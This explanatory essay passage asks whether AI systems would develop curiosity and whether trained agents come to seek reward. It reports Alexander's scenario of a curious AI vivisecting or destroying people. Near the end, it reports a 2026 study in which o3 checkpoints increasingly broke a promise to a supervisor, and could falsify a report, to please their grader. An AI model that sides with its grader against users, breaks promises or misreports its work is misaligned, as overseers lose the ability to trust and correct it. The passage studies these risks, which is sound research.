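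One objection is that some discoveries are valuable in ways nobody could have calculated beforehand. A curious person digs up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI could notice how often such searches find something valuable and adopt a policy based on that. Suppose one odd patch in a thousand hides something worth 500. Digging is then worth 0.5 on average, so even an AI that doesn't enjoy digging should dig if the resources it would use are worth 0.2, and walk on if they are worth 1.

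They also think human curiosity is a poor guide to what is worth knowing. People were long satisfied with the explanation that Thor throws lightning bolts, while students today are often bored by the mathematics of lightning, which is far more useful.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has no curiosity drive and wants only to make as many titanium cubes as possible. It may understand that it would enjoy being curious, but it declines to give itself the drive because it predicts that a curious version of itself would use some resources to satisfy its curiosity and make fewer cubes. They compare adding the drive to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors but doesn't make you any better at buying groceries.

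They add that an AI with a curiosity drive might replace the drive with a more efficient calculation. This is harder to reconcile with the titanium example. If the AI values discovery as an end, it should predict that it would discover less after the change and refuse for the same reason the cube-maker did. The replacement makes sense only if the AI regards its curiosity as a tool or cares more about other things. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this by making an exception for AIs that prefer to investigate emotionally. They also concede that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate, though probably not ones like human curiosity.

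The essayist Gwern reaches a similar conclusion in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* by asking when curiosity is useful. The world must be unpredictable, but not so random that there is nothing to learn. The agent must be able to act on what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefits to outweigh the effort of learning it. If any of these conditions fails, curiosity isn't useful and agents won't develop it. Gwern thinks this is why young animals are more curious than old ones.

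Many AI systems don't have an animal's limitations. They can copy one another's experience, practice in simulations, and learn from records of what humans have already tried. A fleet of robots can also divide exploration among its members. If the evidence gives one theory a 70% chance and another 30%, about 70 out of 100 robots can act as though the first theory were certain and 30 as though the second were. Gwern compares these robots to closed-minded fanatics. No individual robot is curious, but the fleet still learns which theory is right.

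Byrnes, Soares and Gwern largely agree that a mature AI could manage without a curiosity drive. They differ more over whether training can start without one, and that probably depends on how the AI is built. An agent learning Montezuma's Revenge from scratch gets almost nowhere without a bonus, which supports Byrnes. A language model starts with a huge amount of text by people who have already done the exploring, and Gwern notes that GPT-4 worked well without built-in drives. Byrnes's argument applies mainly to AI that learns from its own experience, so the success of language models doesn't refute it.

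### The hope that a curious AI would value people

Elon Musk has proposed deliberately giving AI curiosity as a goal. When he introduced xAI in July 2023, he said a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He added that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined were probably less interesting. Musk preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might become the opposite.

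Musk later wrote that the goals of Grok, xAI's chatbot, include being "eternally curious to know the deeper truth" and appreciating beauty, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Responds to Claims That AI Will Threaten Humanity Like Terminator*. This describes what Musk wants Grok to be like, but doesn't show that training gave it those goals.

In a related post on an internet forum, the writer hoped that a curious AI would discover the importance of empathy and cooperation by interacting with people, but didn't think curiosity was enough and wanted a system of punishments as a fail-safe. A commenter suggested that an AI trying to learn as fast as possible would avoid destroying complex things it couldn't yet predict, especially living and intelligent ones. The commenter also warned that the AI might be curious about what happens when it pokes us, or might destroy us before finding out that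 we were interesting.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He wrote that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and then study the rest in simulations, because keeping a whole society going is an inefficient way to learn about it. Soares has made the same point about efficiency.

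Musk compares people with Mars, but a curious AI would compare them with the most informative thing it could do with the same resources. If each year of watching human society taught it half as much as the year before, all the later years combined would teach it only as much as the first. If it could learn more by turning the Earth into a giant particle accelerator (one of Alexander's examples), it would have a reason to do so. An AI that values information has some reason to preserve a system it hasn't finished studying, but it might be satisfied with a detailed recording.

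The definition of curiosity matters here too. Alexander notes that by some measures, random noise is more complex than humans. The Shannon agent would prefer a rich enough source of noise to any person. The Kullback–Leibler agent would not, but after learning everything it could about people, it would have no further use for them.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could train the intended kind of curiosity. Suppose the designers reward an AI for acting curious, and it explores jungles and sends probes to Neptune. It might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which it could easily achieve by destroying the solar system, since there is nothing to know about empty space. Alexander would rather build an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people.

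### Do agents come to want what training rewards?

Alexander's last objection is about the gap between the behavior designers reward and the goal an AI learns. Alex Turner examines this gap in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, even if that thinking wasn't about reward. Rewarding a robot for putting trash in a bin strengthens its habits of noticing trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn that a button delivers its reward, but it has no reason to press the button if its goal is to put away trash.

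Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner points out that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well in training. Theorems that a learner will end up maximizing reward don't settle what a trained agent will seek, because they assume that the learner tries everything. A real-world agent that tried everything would soon kill itself, much as Cohen, Catt and Hutter's theorem suggests.

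Turner's argument implies that an agent trained with a surprise bonus may come to want something other than surprise. If it usually earned the bonus by going through doors, it might learn to like opening doors, and keep opening them even when every room was familiar. That goal would be less general than curiosity, but it could still interfere with a task. Turner also accepts that an agent that presses a reward button early in training may learn to keep pressing it. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands the consequences, whereas Metoyer's agents had access to their reset button from the start.

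Turner limits the argument to methods such as PPO that adjust a policy directly, and said in 2022 that he hadn't worked out what happens when training starts from a language model. He has since become less skeptical that such models could learn to seek reward. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

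*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether this happens in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The test was whether each version would side with its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, against its users or developers.

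A model might recognize a preference stated in its instructions as a test, so the researchers changed its beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents. One copy of the model was trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy was trained to believe the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

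| How often the model broke its promise | Grader wants the task finished, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. They also taught the models invented preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions sided with the grader more often, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The researchers examined other explanations, including that later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, and concluded that none could explain the results.

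These results make it less safe to assume that trained models in general will ignore the source of their reward. Late in training, the model usually gave up on the coding task when it believed the grader preferred honesty, which looks a lot like putting reward ahead of the task. But the test can't show whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It also covers only one training run and mostly short programming tasks.

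Turner reported no experiment, and Højmark and colleagues studied approval from a grader rather than a surprise bonus, so neither tested curiosity directly. A direct test could train one model with a surprise bonus and another without it, remove the bonus, and then offer both models the book about the architect when buying it would slightly hurt their performance on the task. If the first model kept buying such books even though it knew they wouldn't help, its curiosity would have persisted without the reward that produced it.
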